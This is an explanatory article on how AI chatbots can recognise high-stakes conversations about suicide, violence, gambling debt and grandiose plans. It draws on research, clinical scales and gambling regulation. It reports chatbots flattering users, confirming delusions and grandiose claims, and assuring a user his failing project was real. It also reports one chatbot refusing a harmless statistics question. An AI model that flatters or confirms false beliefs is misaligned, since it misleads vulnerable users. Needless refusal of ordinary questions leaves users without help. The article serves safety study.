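# How AI systems can recognize that a conversation has become high-stakes, and what they should do then

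## What makes a conversation high-stakes

A conversation with an AI system is high-stakes when the system's replies or actions could contribute to serious real-world harm to the user or others. These systems are mostly general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. People ask them about homework, recipes, contracts, symptoms and grief, often in the same conversation, so one that starts as small talk can end with someone deciding whether to take out a loan, stop a medicine or go on living. AI companies and researchers are working on how a system can notice when the possible harm has gone from low to high, and what it should do then.

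### Severity, likelihood and reversibility

The stakes of a conversation depend on how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether anyone can undo it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its model Claude should behave, includes all three, though it treats reversibility as part of severity. It also lists other considerations, including how many people the harm would reach, whether the person at risk consented to it, how vulnerable that person is, and how much the answer adds to what is already freely available.

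The harder a harm is to reverse, the earlier a system needs to recognize the risk. Someone who follows a poor household budget can correct it next month, but a gambling debt may take ten years to pay off, and nobody can reverse a death. When the harm is reversible, a system that misses the first warning usually gets another chance to respond.

The more severe a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to make a conversation high-stakes. Anthropic suggests that the model imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that it should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to hurt others. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide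 prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. The others are at real risk too, so a system can be right to treat a conversation as high-stakes even if nothing bad follows.

### Topic, tone and intent

A conversation about a sensitive topic is not necessarily high-stakes. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a RAND comparison of chatbots in which Gemini did not directly answer when asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. The researchers had classed that question as very low risk; a student might ask it for a statistics assignment. High-stakes questions also come up in conversations about everyday subjects. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic classed about 38,000 of 639,000 Claude conversations, or 6%, as requests for advice on a personal decision.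 These included many high-stakes questions about credit card debt, medication doses, immigration and infant care. Some users said they had come to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, which raises the stakes further because nobody else will catch a bad answer.

The same advice can also be safe for one reader and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) therefore defines "user welfare safety" as how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it, given that person's circumstances. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) measures this effect in real conversations from four countries of the Global South. It scored each response once in isolation and once alongside the chronic conditions, medications and mental-health history that the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk was 1.35 to 1.64 times as large when this history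 was included. A topic filter would have missed the risk in fitness and lifestyle coaching, which looked like one of the safest categories in isolation. With the history included, the odds that these conversations moved into the high-risk band were 3.2 times those for general health information.

Tone is an unreliable sign of stakes, since people can be angry about trivial things and calm about serious ones. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) needed high-stakes and low-stakes examples to train small classifiers to spot contexts in which a language model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. Their low-stakes set includes a furious rant about friends who cannot agree where to have dinner, while the high-stakes set includes an equally angry message about negligence on a construction site. A polite, unemotional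 question about monthly loan payments may concern everything a family has. When the researchers first asked a language model to write the examples, it relied on particular words to convey the stakes. They had to redesign the procedure because a classifier trained on those examples could have scored well just by learning the vocabulary.

Malicious intent can raise the stakes of a conversation, but it is not the same thing as high stakes. Anthropic wants Claude to explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says the knife is for killing their sister. Anthropic also holds that some requests are fine to answer even if most of the people sending them mean harm, because the harm they could do is small. Many high-stakes conversations involve no ill will towards anyone.

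### Three invented users

Owen asks a chatbot to help him plan a monthly budget. A few messages later, he asks how betting odds work. Then he asks how much he could borrow against his car, and how large a bet would clear the loan if his team won. The possible harm has grown from a month of overspending to a debt his household cannot afford, and that harm is quite likely.

Ruth has lost her job and asks an AI system to improve her cover letter. She mentions that she isn't sleeping. Later she writes that her sister would have an easier life without her to worry about, and towards the end she asks how people find a good home for a dog. She never mentions suicide. Most people who send messages like these will not die by suicide, but the conversation is high-stakes because the possible harm is death, which can't be undone.

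Felix tells a chatbot his idea for an app that tracks repairs in his neighbourhood, and the chatbot praises it. Over several evenings the idea grows into a new way of running cities, then into a mission that only he can carry out. He asks the chatbot to write a resignation letter and a message urging four friends to put in their savings. He can undo almost everything until he sends them, but after that the harm reaches other people.

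In Felix's case, the system has helped raise the stakes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) treats stakes as a property of the whole situation that any speaker can change, so its classifier reads the assistant's turns as well as the user's. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found some in which the assistant endorsed grandiose claims about the user's identity with words like "CONFIRMED". In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. Felix would probably have clicked the thumbs-up too, so a company that looked only for dissatisfied users would miss him.

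### Why the change is hard to see

Almost no single message from Owen, Ruth or Felix would alarm a stranger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same pattern in real use. A request that looks ordinary alone can mean something quite different when read with earlier signs of distress, which may be in another conversation. Ruth's question about the dog is an example. Saltz and Leibowicz report that when Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, tested four leading chatbots with Stanford psychiatrists in 2025, the systems had become better at answering explicit cries for help but kept missing "breadcrumbs", the small warning signs that build up over a long exchange. The assessment attributed this to the chatbots processing each message independently. Developers have since replaced those models, but the difficulty comes as much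 from the conversations as from the software.

The system also knows very little about the person and cannot check what it is told. A friend would hear Ruth's voice and a bank would see Owen's account, but a chatbot generally has only the text. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the strongest predictor of suicide is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, and most AI systems have no access to that history. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves or their intentions, and a debt counsellor preparing a training exercise could write exactly what Owen wrote.

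The level of risk can also change. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can approach a crisis and draw back from it within one conversation, so a risk label that was right at the tenth turn may be wrong at the thirtieth.

### How rare the cases are

Harmless conversations also far outnumber high-stakes ones. The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts these groups at about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users.

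OpenAI cautioned that these cases are so rare that small differences in measurement can shift the figures considerably, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. It also noted that the categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The 0.15% figure for suicide covers only explicit indicators, so it would leave out Ruth. Unlike suicidal intent, heightened attachment to a chatbot is not always high-stakes in the sense of severe, likely and irreversible harm.

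The rate also depends on whether one counts messages or users. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the weekly rate among users, so a system that examines messages one at a time is looking for something much rarer than one that examines a person's whole week.

OpenAI's May 2026 post on context gives no updated rates. The newer figures come from conversations with Claude and measure different things. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what users did afterward.

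Under a broader definition, far more conversations count as high-stakes. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort nearly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 into four tiers, based on how irreversible the task was, who outside would see the result and how large its impact could be. The top tier, "high stakes", held 12% of the conversations that contained a task to assess, and about 24% of those on legal and financial matters. These conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 in the lowest tier. The tiers reflect how much damage an error would do, but not how likely that damage is, so a routine contract can fall in the top tier. Validation was also limited, since the researchers checked each measure by hand against only ten conversations and adjusted the instructions until the model agreed with them on all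 ten. Still, the gap between 12% and a fraction of one percent comes mostly from the difference in definitions, so a claim about how common high-stakes conversations are is hard to interpret unless it defines the term.

### Counting the errors

The base rate is the share of examined cases that are truly high-stakes, and it largely determines how useful a detector can be. Suppose a company examines one week of conversations from a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are truly in a high-stakes conversation. Its detector flags 80% of those users, and 1% of everyone else, as possibly being in one.

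| | Truly high-stakes | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 9,985 (false positives) | 11,185 |
| Not flagged | 300 (false negatives) | 988,515 | 988,815 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of high-stakes cases that the detector flags, here 1,200 of 1,500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 99%. A false positive is a harmless case that the detector flags, and a false negative is a high-stakes case that it misses. Even at these rates, only about one flag in nine is correct, because harmless cases far outnumber high-stakes ones. The share of flags that are correct is called the positive predictive value. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

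The same arithmetic explains why the company was so careful about its own estimates. Counting the flags in the table would give a rate of 1.1%, more than seven times the true one. The table also depends on knowing which 1,500 users belong in the first column. In practice, people have to judge that from the same text the detector uses, and they disagree.

### From sign to hand-off

Catching a case like Ruth's takes several steps. The system first has to notice signs, such as the remark about her sister and the question about the dog. It then has to accumulate evidence across the conversation, since neither message means much alone and they may be forty turns apart. A detector scores the accumulated evidence and flags the conversation if the score is above a chosen threshold. The flag should change the reply, perhaps by having the chatbot ask Ruth directly how she is instead of listing animal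 shelters. In some cases, the system then hands the case off to a reviewer at the company, a relative, a crisis line or the police.

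## Signs of danger to life: suicide, self-harm and violence

To recognize signs of suicide risk, an AI system can borrow from clinicians, who have been grading that risk for decades. They use a range, with a wish not to wake up at the low end and a suicide attempt at the high end.

### How clinicians grade suicide risk

The best-known instrument is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a short set of questions that doctors, teachers and police officers can ask without training in mental health. *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, a systematic review, lists the scale's five levels of suicidal thinking and its separate record of behaviour. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of how each might appear in a conversation with a chatbot.

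| Level | What the person reports | How it might appear in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | Wishing to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | "I'd be fine with tomorrow not coming." |
| 2. Active thoughts | Thoughts of suicide, with no method in mind | "The suicidal thoughts are back." |
| 3. Thoughts with a method | Having considered how, without intending to act | A question about how dangerous something in the house is |
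| 4. Intent | Some intention of acting on the thoughts | "This time I think I'll go through with it." |
| 5. Intent with a plan | An intention to act, with at least some details worked out | "After Thursday none of this will matter." |
| Behaviour | Preparations, or an attempt, including one that the person or someone else stopped | Goodbye letters, or giving away valued possessions |

Level 4 is much more urgent than level 3. In the outpatient version of the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, the sample answer for level 3 comes from someone who has thought about a method but would never go through with it. Triage guides usually class intent, a plan or recent suicidal behaviour as high risk. The Columbia Lighthouse Project, which promotes the scale, asks users in its *FAQ* not to treat people at low or moderate risk as if they were at high risk, since an outpatient referral is enough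 for them. It reports that only 1 to 2% of the people screened need more acute care.

Clinicians also consider how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the person can control them, the reasons for them and what is keeping the person from acting on them. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), the scale's validation study, also found that adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts that, at their worst, included intent had four times the risk of a later attempt associated with current suicidal thoughts. A detector that keeps only the latest or the average level of distress would lose this evidence. Saltz and Leibowicz add circumstances that raise the risk, such as legal trouble, isolation and access to means.

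Signs that someone intends to act are a better guide to urgency than despair. Someone who writes three paragraphs about feeling worthless may be in less immediate danger than someone who mentions in passing that they have written goodbye letters and given their cat to a neighbour.

The Columbia scale depends on someone asking its questions. A chatbot usually has only what the user volunteers, so a user who appears to be at level 2 (general suicidal thoughts) may actually be at level 5 (a specific plan and the intent to act on it). Asking about suicide seems to be safe. The Columbia Lighthouse Project cites a review of 13 studies, none of which found that asking led to a statistically significant rise in suicidal thoughts.

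Clinicians who ask the same questions don't all use the same threshold for risk. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* describes the evidence on the scale's measurement quality as mixed. The studies it reviewed usually counted any recent suicidal thought as a positive result, but one excluded passive wishes to be dead. Saltz and Leibowicz also report a debate about whether, and to what extent, people should be assigned risk levels. Someone labeled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never voiced, while someone labeled "high-risk" may have recovered and then suffer harm in the mental health system. The levels are more useful to a detector as a list of signs to look for than as a judgment of the user's risk.

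Some people injure themselves with no wish to die, often to relieve emotional pain or to feel in control. Clinicians distinguish this from suicidal behaviour, although it often occurs in people who also have suicidal thoughts, and it raises the risk of suicide later. Users who mention self-harm may not say whether they want to die. A detector should record self-harm as a danger in its own right, without assuming that the user wants to die or treating the user as safe if they say they don't.

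### Signs of planned violence

Many more people say they want to hurt someone than ever try to, so assessors look for signs that a person has gone from feeling angry to preparing to act. An angry message is mostly about what somebody else did, whereas a plan is about what the user is going to do and needs a target, a means and an occasion.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) gives criteria for a safety system at Sword Health, a digital health company that employs most of the paper's authors. The criteria for harm to others include present or future threats, violent thoughts about an identifiable person, coercive control, and the abuse or neglect of a child or dependent adult. They also include talk of a weapon, but only together with an identified target, so hunters and collectors don't meet the criteria just by talking about their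 weapons.

Fantasy and fiction are hard to separate from planning. Some people have violent thoughts that horrify them, and fearing that they might act on those thoughts is different from wanting to. A novelist may need a convincing murder, but rarely needs to know when a real neighbour leaves for work. When a request for fiction involves real people, places or dates, there is reason to doubt that the story is its only purpose.

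A user planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing, because someone who has already settled them has no need to type them. Suppose Colin complains about a former manager for a week, then stops and asks how to find out which days someone works in the office. He already knows whom he is angry with, so he asks only about the schedule. He hasn't given a name, a weapon or a date, and he may only want to return his laptop.

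A chatbot can't always get missing details by asking. Areias and colleagues instruct the model to clarify whether there is a current or future risk, but not to investigate names, locations or timelines. This keeps the chatbot from interrogating people, but it also leaves the detector without some of the most informative details.

There is less evidence on violence in these conversations than on suicide. Areias and colleagues created their test cases on violence by having a language model rewrite mental-health narratives from the viewpoint of someone who intends harm. Their psychologists agreed less about these cases than about self-harm cases, partly because it is hard to judge when a threat is specific enough to act on.

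### Explicit and implicit signals

A signal of danger is explicit if the user states the danger outright and implicit if a reader has to infer it from context. People disagree about how much inference is reasonable. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026) sets out six categories of mental health crisis, developed with psychologists, practitioners and academics who had lived experience of mental illness. The categories are suicidal ideation (thoughts of wanting to die or end one's life), self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking behaviours such as reckless driving.

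The study's earlier version, by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), defines each category. The violent thoughts category includes both users who want revenge and users who are terrified of losing control, so the label says little about how dangerous a user is. The examples of suicidal ideation include a person wondering whether everyone would be better off without them. Ruth's remark about her sister would probably qualify, although it would not reach even level 1 of the Columbia scale, because she hasn't said that she wants to be dead. Saltz and Leibowicz give a reason to take her remark seriously anyway. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, people can come to want to die when they feel both that they are a burden and that they don't belong.

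Messages that seem harmless separately can suggest a risk of suicide when read together. Suppose a father tells a chatbot that since his divorce he sees his children only every other Sunday. Several turns later, he asks for ideas for a day out because he wants their last Sunday to be perfect. Each message has many ordinary explanations on its own; he could be about to move abroad, for example. Fewer explanations fit both, and one is that he plans to kill himself. A detector would have to pick up the word "last" and the absence of anything in the conversation that explains it.

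A disclosure can change what a practical request means. Ruth may be preparing for death when she asks about a home for a dog, and so may another user who asks about life insurance or how to share passwords.

A user can also present a farewell note as fiction. For example, a user might ask for help with a story that ends with a woman's letter to her brother. It may be only a story, but the request is more concerning if the brother shares a name with the user's own brother, if the letter explains where to find the bank papers, or if the user wants the letter finished tonight and doesn't care about the rest of the plot.

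Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested how five language models replied to about 2,000 messages from public mental-health datasets. The models generally handled explicit disclosures, but all of them had trouble with indirect or ambiguous messages and with requests for information from people who gave no reason for asking. In one case, when a user asked a factual-sounding question about injury and pain, gpt-4o-mini listed medical explanations without asking why the user wanted to know. The share of replies rated harmful ranged from 0.26% for gpt-5-nano to 2.79% for grok-4-fast, whose rate on self-harm messages was 17.5%.

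The researchers also found that models gave neutral, factual answers to messages that the same models could label as signs of a crisis. A model can therefore recognize a crisis and still fail to address it in its reply, which is a reason to run a separate detector.

These results have limits. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and one of them, gpt-4o-mini, rated all the replies, including its own. Each model also received a single block of user text with no conversation history, so the test covers vague wording but not clues spread over many turns, like Marek's.

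### Look-alikes

A detector that responds to hints of danger will also flag people who are in no danger. Someone who writes that their commute is killing them is exaggerating a minor complaint, and the conversation usually carries on as before. A teenager who types out a bleak verse may just like the song. Software can check whether the words are published lyrics, but a match doesn't rule out danger, because people sometimes borrow a song when they can't find their own words.

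Areias and colleagues added a second check to filter out such cases. It typically dismisses figures of speech, reflections on past events with no sign of current risk, academic or clinical discussion, and talk about safety planning from users who express no intent to harm. If a remark is ambiguous, the chatbot asks for clarification first.

Past events are the hardest of these to judge, because an earlier attempt is also the strongest predictor of suicide. A woman might describe an attempt she made at nineteen to explain why she now volunteers for a crisis line. The same account from someone who lost their job this morning would be much more worrying. The Sword Health policy therefore treats history alone as neither safe nor dangerous, and bases the judgment on evidence of present risk.

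A research question can have the same wording as a dangerous one. A nursing student tends to ask about groups of patients and published evidence, so a question about one person, house or evening deserves more attention. The user's stated profession helps less, because the system can't verify it.

The person in danger may be someone other than the user, such as a friend the user is worried about. If a man asks how to help a roommate who has begun giving away his belongings, the conversation is high-stakes, but the man himself is not the one who needs suicide counselling. A detector with only two labels, "safe" and "at risk", cannot classify this case correctly, so it should also record who is in danger. This applies to violence as well. The Sword Health category of harm to others includes signs that a child or an older adult may be suffering abuse, so a flagged user may be a neighbour trying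 to protect someone.

Treating a message as a crisis when it only resembles one can do harm. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues rated replies on a five-point scale, where a reply that wrongly assumes a crisis and frightens the user gets the lowest score.

### Why experts disagree about the turning point

To train a detector, researchers need people to mark which examples contain danger, and experts disagree about them. In a study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, four experts sorted 206 messages into categories with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time, compared with 36% of the time for risk-taking. The experts rarely confused the other categories.

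It is harder still to say when a conversation turns. Areias and colleagues had five psychologists label the user's messages in 662 conversations between a chatbot and a language model that played a patient. Three or five of them read each conversation. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is how much the raters actually disagreed, and D_e is how much they would disagree if someone assigned the same labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The psychologists reached an alpha of 0.79 on whole conversations and 0.60 on single turns.

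Part of that gap may come from how alpha handles rare labels. Suppose two psychologists each mark 10 of 100 turns as risky, and 6 of those turns are the same. They disagree on 8 turns, so D_o is 0.08. If they had each picked their 10 turns at random, they would disagree on about 18. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.18, or 0.56, even though they gave the same label to 92 turns. Gwet's AC1, another agreement coefficient, is less sensitive to rare labels and is 0.90 in this example. In the Sword Health study, AC1 was higher for turns (0.88) than for conversations (0.80), whereas alpha was higher for conversations.

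In most conversations, the psychologists first saw danger at the same turn. When they disagreed, their choices were 1.97 turns apart on average, in conversations that averaged about 14 turns. Real users may well be more ambiguous than simulated patients, so the gap could be wider in practice.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) had less success with turn-by-turn ratings. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, asked three clinicians to judge 492 chatbot replies in simulated crisis conversations. Agreement (kappa) was 0.03 on how safe a reply was and 0.05 on whether it was fit to send. It was 0.64 when the same clinicians checked final replies against specific criteria. The researchers withdrew the turn-by-turn ratings as unreliable. Those ratings concerned the chatbot's replies, so they are only indirect evidence about when a user's danger becomes visible. Like alpha,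 kappa handles lopsided labels poorly, and it would be low if the clinicians had judged almost every reply safe.

Areias and colleagues consider disagreement inherent in the task, since experienced clinicians can reasonably need different amounts of evidence before they act. Rein and colleagues traced some of the disagreement among their clinicians to unclear instructions, which they could fix. Among the criteria for final replies, the clinicians agreed least on whether the chatbot had recognized the user's distress. They agreed on 79% of these judgements when the distress was implicit and 74% when it was explicit, so subtlety doesn't explain the disagreement. The instructions had not specified whether a reply must name the distress or could show recognition by acting on it. With better instructions, clinicians could likewise agree on whether Ruth's remark about her sister is enough for a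 flag, but they still couldn't establish how much danger she was in when she wrote it.

A developer who trains a detector to find the moment a conversation becomes risky is therefore training it to copy a labelling convention. Areias and colleagues counted a turn as risky if any one psychologist flagged it. That rule favours early warnings, but it also gives a conversation read by five psychologists more chances to be labelled risky than one read by three. A majority vote would tend to put the onset later. Developers can instead preserve the disagreement by training the detector to predict the share of experts who flagged each turn. If two of five psychologists flagged a turn, its target would be 0.4.

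Tests need similar tolerance. The Sword Health system caught 92% of risky conversations but only 57% of risky turns, and some of the difference probably comes from uncertain labels. A detector that flags a conversation two turns after one psychologist did is about as close to that psychologist's judgment as a second psychologist who disagreed would be. The length of the delay matters less than what happens during it. If Ruth has only talked about her cover letter, the delay does little harm, but it does more if the chatbot has already sent her a list of animal shelters.

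## Signs of financial ruin and of grandiose plans

A conversation about money becomes high-stakes when the user is about to risk something they can't afford to lose. The signs are in the plan, especially where the money comes from and how soon the user has to move it.

### When talk about money becomes dangerous

Chasing losses means betting more to win back money already lost. Suppose Owen loses £500 of borrowed money, then borrows another £500 and bets it at even odds to clear the debt. If he loses again, he owes £1,000, so his next bet has to be twice as large. Five losses in a row, counting the first, would leave him owing £8,000, and at fair odds this would happen to one in 32 people who bet this way. A question about how large a bet would clear a loan is therefore much more worrying than a question about how odds work.

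Borrowing to bet or invest is dangerous even without earlier losses, because the user can lose more than their savings and end up in debt. The harm is also greater when the user stakes a home or someone else's savings. A parent or friend who hands over money may not know the odds.

Secrecy can mean that the user expects someone to object. If a man asks how to keep a loan off a joint bank statement, he has probably thought about what his wife would say. But a woman who hides money from a violent husband may be protecting herself, so the reason for the secrecy matters.

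A deadline leaves less time for anyone to find a flaw in the plan. Fraudsters often impose one for that reason, and a user who thinks they are investing may be the victim of a scam. The danger is greatest just before a step that is hard to reverse, such as a cryptocurrency transfer or the sale of a house.

No single sign shows that someone is heading for financial ruin. A couple buying their first home borrow heavily, face a deadline and sign a contract that is hard to get out of, but they aren't trying to recover a loss or hiding the purchase from anyone it could hurt.

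### What gambling operators have to watch for

Online gambling operators in Great Britain already have to look for signs like these, and their rules are the most developed working parallel. The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, a binding condition of their licences, requires them to monitor seven kinds of indicator from the moment a customer opens an account:

- how much the customer spends
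- patterns in that spending
- time spent gambling
- gambling behaviour
- what the customer tells the operator
- use of tools such as deposit limits
- account data, such as failed deposits

The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) gives examples of warning signs, including chasing losses, large deposits on payday, longer sessions, gambling overnight, asking for a bonus after losing, and becoming evasive when the operator asks for information. A big win can also be a warning sign, because betting high stakes afterwards may hide harmful gambling or lead to it.

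Operators must match their response to the number and strength of the signs. The mildest responses include pop-up messages about spending, while stronger ones include phone calls, compulsory spending limits and finally closing the account. If the first signs are strong, the operator must skip the mild steps. It must also automate its response to strong signs, review each automated case by hand and let the customer contest the decision.

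One of the rules requires operators to compare the number of customers they contact with the known rate of problem gambling. If 1% of customers had a gambling problem and an operator contacted only 0.2%, it would be missing at least four out of five problem gamblers. Passing this check proves little, however, because the operator could be contacting the wrong customers. An AI company could check its own flags in the same way, with the same limitation.

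Separate rules, based on net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals), cover customers who may be unable to afford their gambling. The Gambling Commission's *Financial vulnerability check* requires operators to search public records for bankruptcies, court judgments over debt and similar signs. The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) adds a check of credit data for customers who spend much more.

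| Check | Net deposits, age 25 and over | Net deposits, under 25 and other high-risk groups | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records | Over £150 in 30 days | Same | At this level since February 2025 |
| Credit data, first stage | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours | Decided July 2026, start date not set |
| Credit data, final stage | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days | To follow later |

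Tupikova (*Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*, 2026) reported in November that the Commission would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year.

The longer window catches people the shorter one misses. Someone who deposits £900 every ten days and withdraws nothing will never pass £1,000 in a day, but will pass £3,000 with the fourth deposit.

The amount a customer spends doesn't by itself show whether they can afford it. *Financial risk assessments update* (Rhodes, 2026) says that operators will receive an overall risk rating and information on defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears and whether the customer has a debt management plan. Fewer than 3% of accounts would need this assessment. The Commission found that high-spending customers were two to five times as likely as the wider population to have defaulted in the previous year.

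According to Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers*, the Betting and Gaming Council, an industry trade body, objects that the Commission hasn't shown the data to be accurate enough for decisions about individuals, or published a full evaluation of its pilot. Rhodes replies that when credit agencies disagree about a customer, the most likely reason is that one of them has underestimated the customer's difficulties. If so, the errors would be missed cases more often than false alarms, but outsiders can't check this without the full evaluation.

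A chatbot has no access to deposits or credit records, so it can't use these thresholds. But Owen may tell it things that an operator doesn't hear, such as where he would get the money and whether his family knows, and he may do so before he has placed a bet. Of the seven indicators, a chatbot is best placed to use what customers say. The Commission describes an operator that kept offering bonuses to a recently bereaved customer who had told it they were struggling with their gambling. A chatbot would be making the same mistake if it kept calculating stakes for Owen.

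### Signs of a grandiose plan

A plan is grandiose when it rests on an inflated idea of the user's importance or powers. Felix's plan became grandiose when he decided that only he could change how cities work. Other signs are sleeping very little, spending heavily, cutting off people who express doubts, recruiting others, and contacting officials about a discovery. Cutting off doubters is especially worrying because they are the most likely to catch a mistake. Recruitment exposes other people to the risk, and they may know about the plan only from the user.

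CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Chad Nicholls, a 50-year-old from Ohio with a background in coding, whose experience fits several of these signs. He asked ChatGPT for parenting advice, and the conversation turned to his own childhood trauma. After hours of talk, he says, ChatGPT told him that he was teaching it empathy and had discovered a new way to train AI. He spent six months putting time and money into a free therapy chatbot, staying up until two and getting up at six, and withdrew from his family. ChatGPT kept assuring him that the project was real, although it failed whenever he tested it. He recognized his own story in a television report about Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had encouraged to warn government agencies about a mathematical discovery that turned out to mix real mathematics with nonsense.

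Mania, a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, can produce a grandiose plan and financial ruin at the same time. It usually lasts at least a week and occurs mainly in bipolar disorder. Typical symptoms include inflated self-esteem, racing thoughts, a reduced need for sleep, and reckless spending or investment. Suppose Ines has slept three hours a night since Sunday and feels wonderful. She wants help remortgaging her flat to open a chain of shops next month and writing a letter to invite the prime minister to the launch. A system that scored her finances and her mental health separately might rate each as only mildly concerning, though together they suggest an emergency.

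How a user describes lost sleep can help distinguish mania from other problems. Ruth isn't sleeping and is probably worn out, whereas people in a manic episode often feel rested after a few hours and see no problem. But lack of sleep is weak evidence by itself, since new parents and people with two jobs also sleep badly. CBS News doesn't report that Nicholls had mania, and he could have been sleeping four hours a night simply because he was overworked.

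### What researchers have found in real conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had. Some answered a survey that the researchers advertised on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization to which Nicholls and Brooks also belong. Journalists referred some after investigating their cases.

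The logs contain 391,562 messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. This figure doesn't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs without evidence of delusions. Two participants supplied 48% of all the messages, so the totals depend heavily on them.

A language model labelled the messages, using 28 codes for what users and chatbots said. Moore and colleagues checked it on ten random messages for each code, 280 in all. The model applied the code to 49 of them, but most human raters agreed on only 19, a positive predictive value of 39%. It also missed six messages that the humans had marked. Across all the codes, the model therefore found about twice as many examples as people did, although its error rate for delusional thinking alone may differ. Moore and colleagues recommend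 the tool only for broad statistics or for selecting messages for people to review.

The logs are more informative about how these conversations develop. Nine of the 19 involved pseudoscientific theories, and in two the user felt they had to report a discovery to the authorities. One participant came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics. When they decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

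Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million Claude conversations from ordinary use during one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, from "none" to "severe". The potential to distort beliefs counted as severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion.

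About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for instance by acting on a conspiracy theory the assistant had endorsed. In 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending messages the assistant had written and then regretting it. The researchers think these last two rates are probably too low, because users who regret something seldom come back to tell the assistant.

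The ratings could also be wrong in the other direction. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones, so this agreement is weak evidence for a rate as low as 0.076%. For privacy reasons, the study also examined each conversation separately. If Felix started a new chat each evening, the first few would look like ordinary help with an app.

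AI companies' figures about their own products call for some caution. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warns that companies tend to publish results suggesting they have such problems under control. Sharma and colleagues did publish unwelcome results, including an apparent rise during 2025 in the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Users had chosen to give feedback on these conversations, so a change in who gave feedback could explain the rise.

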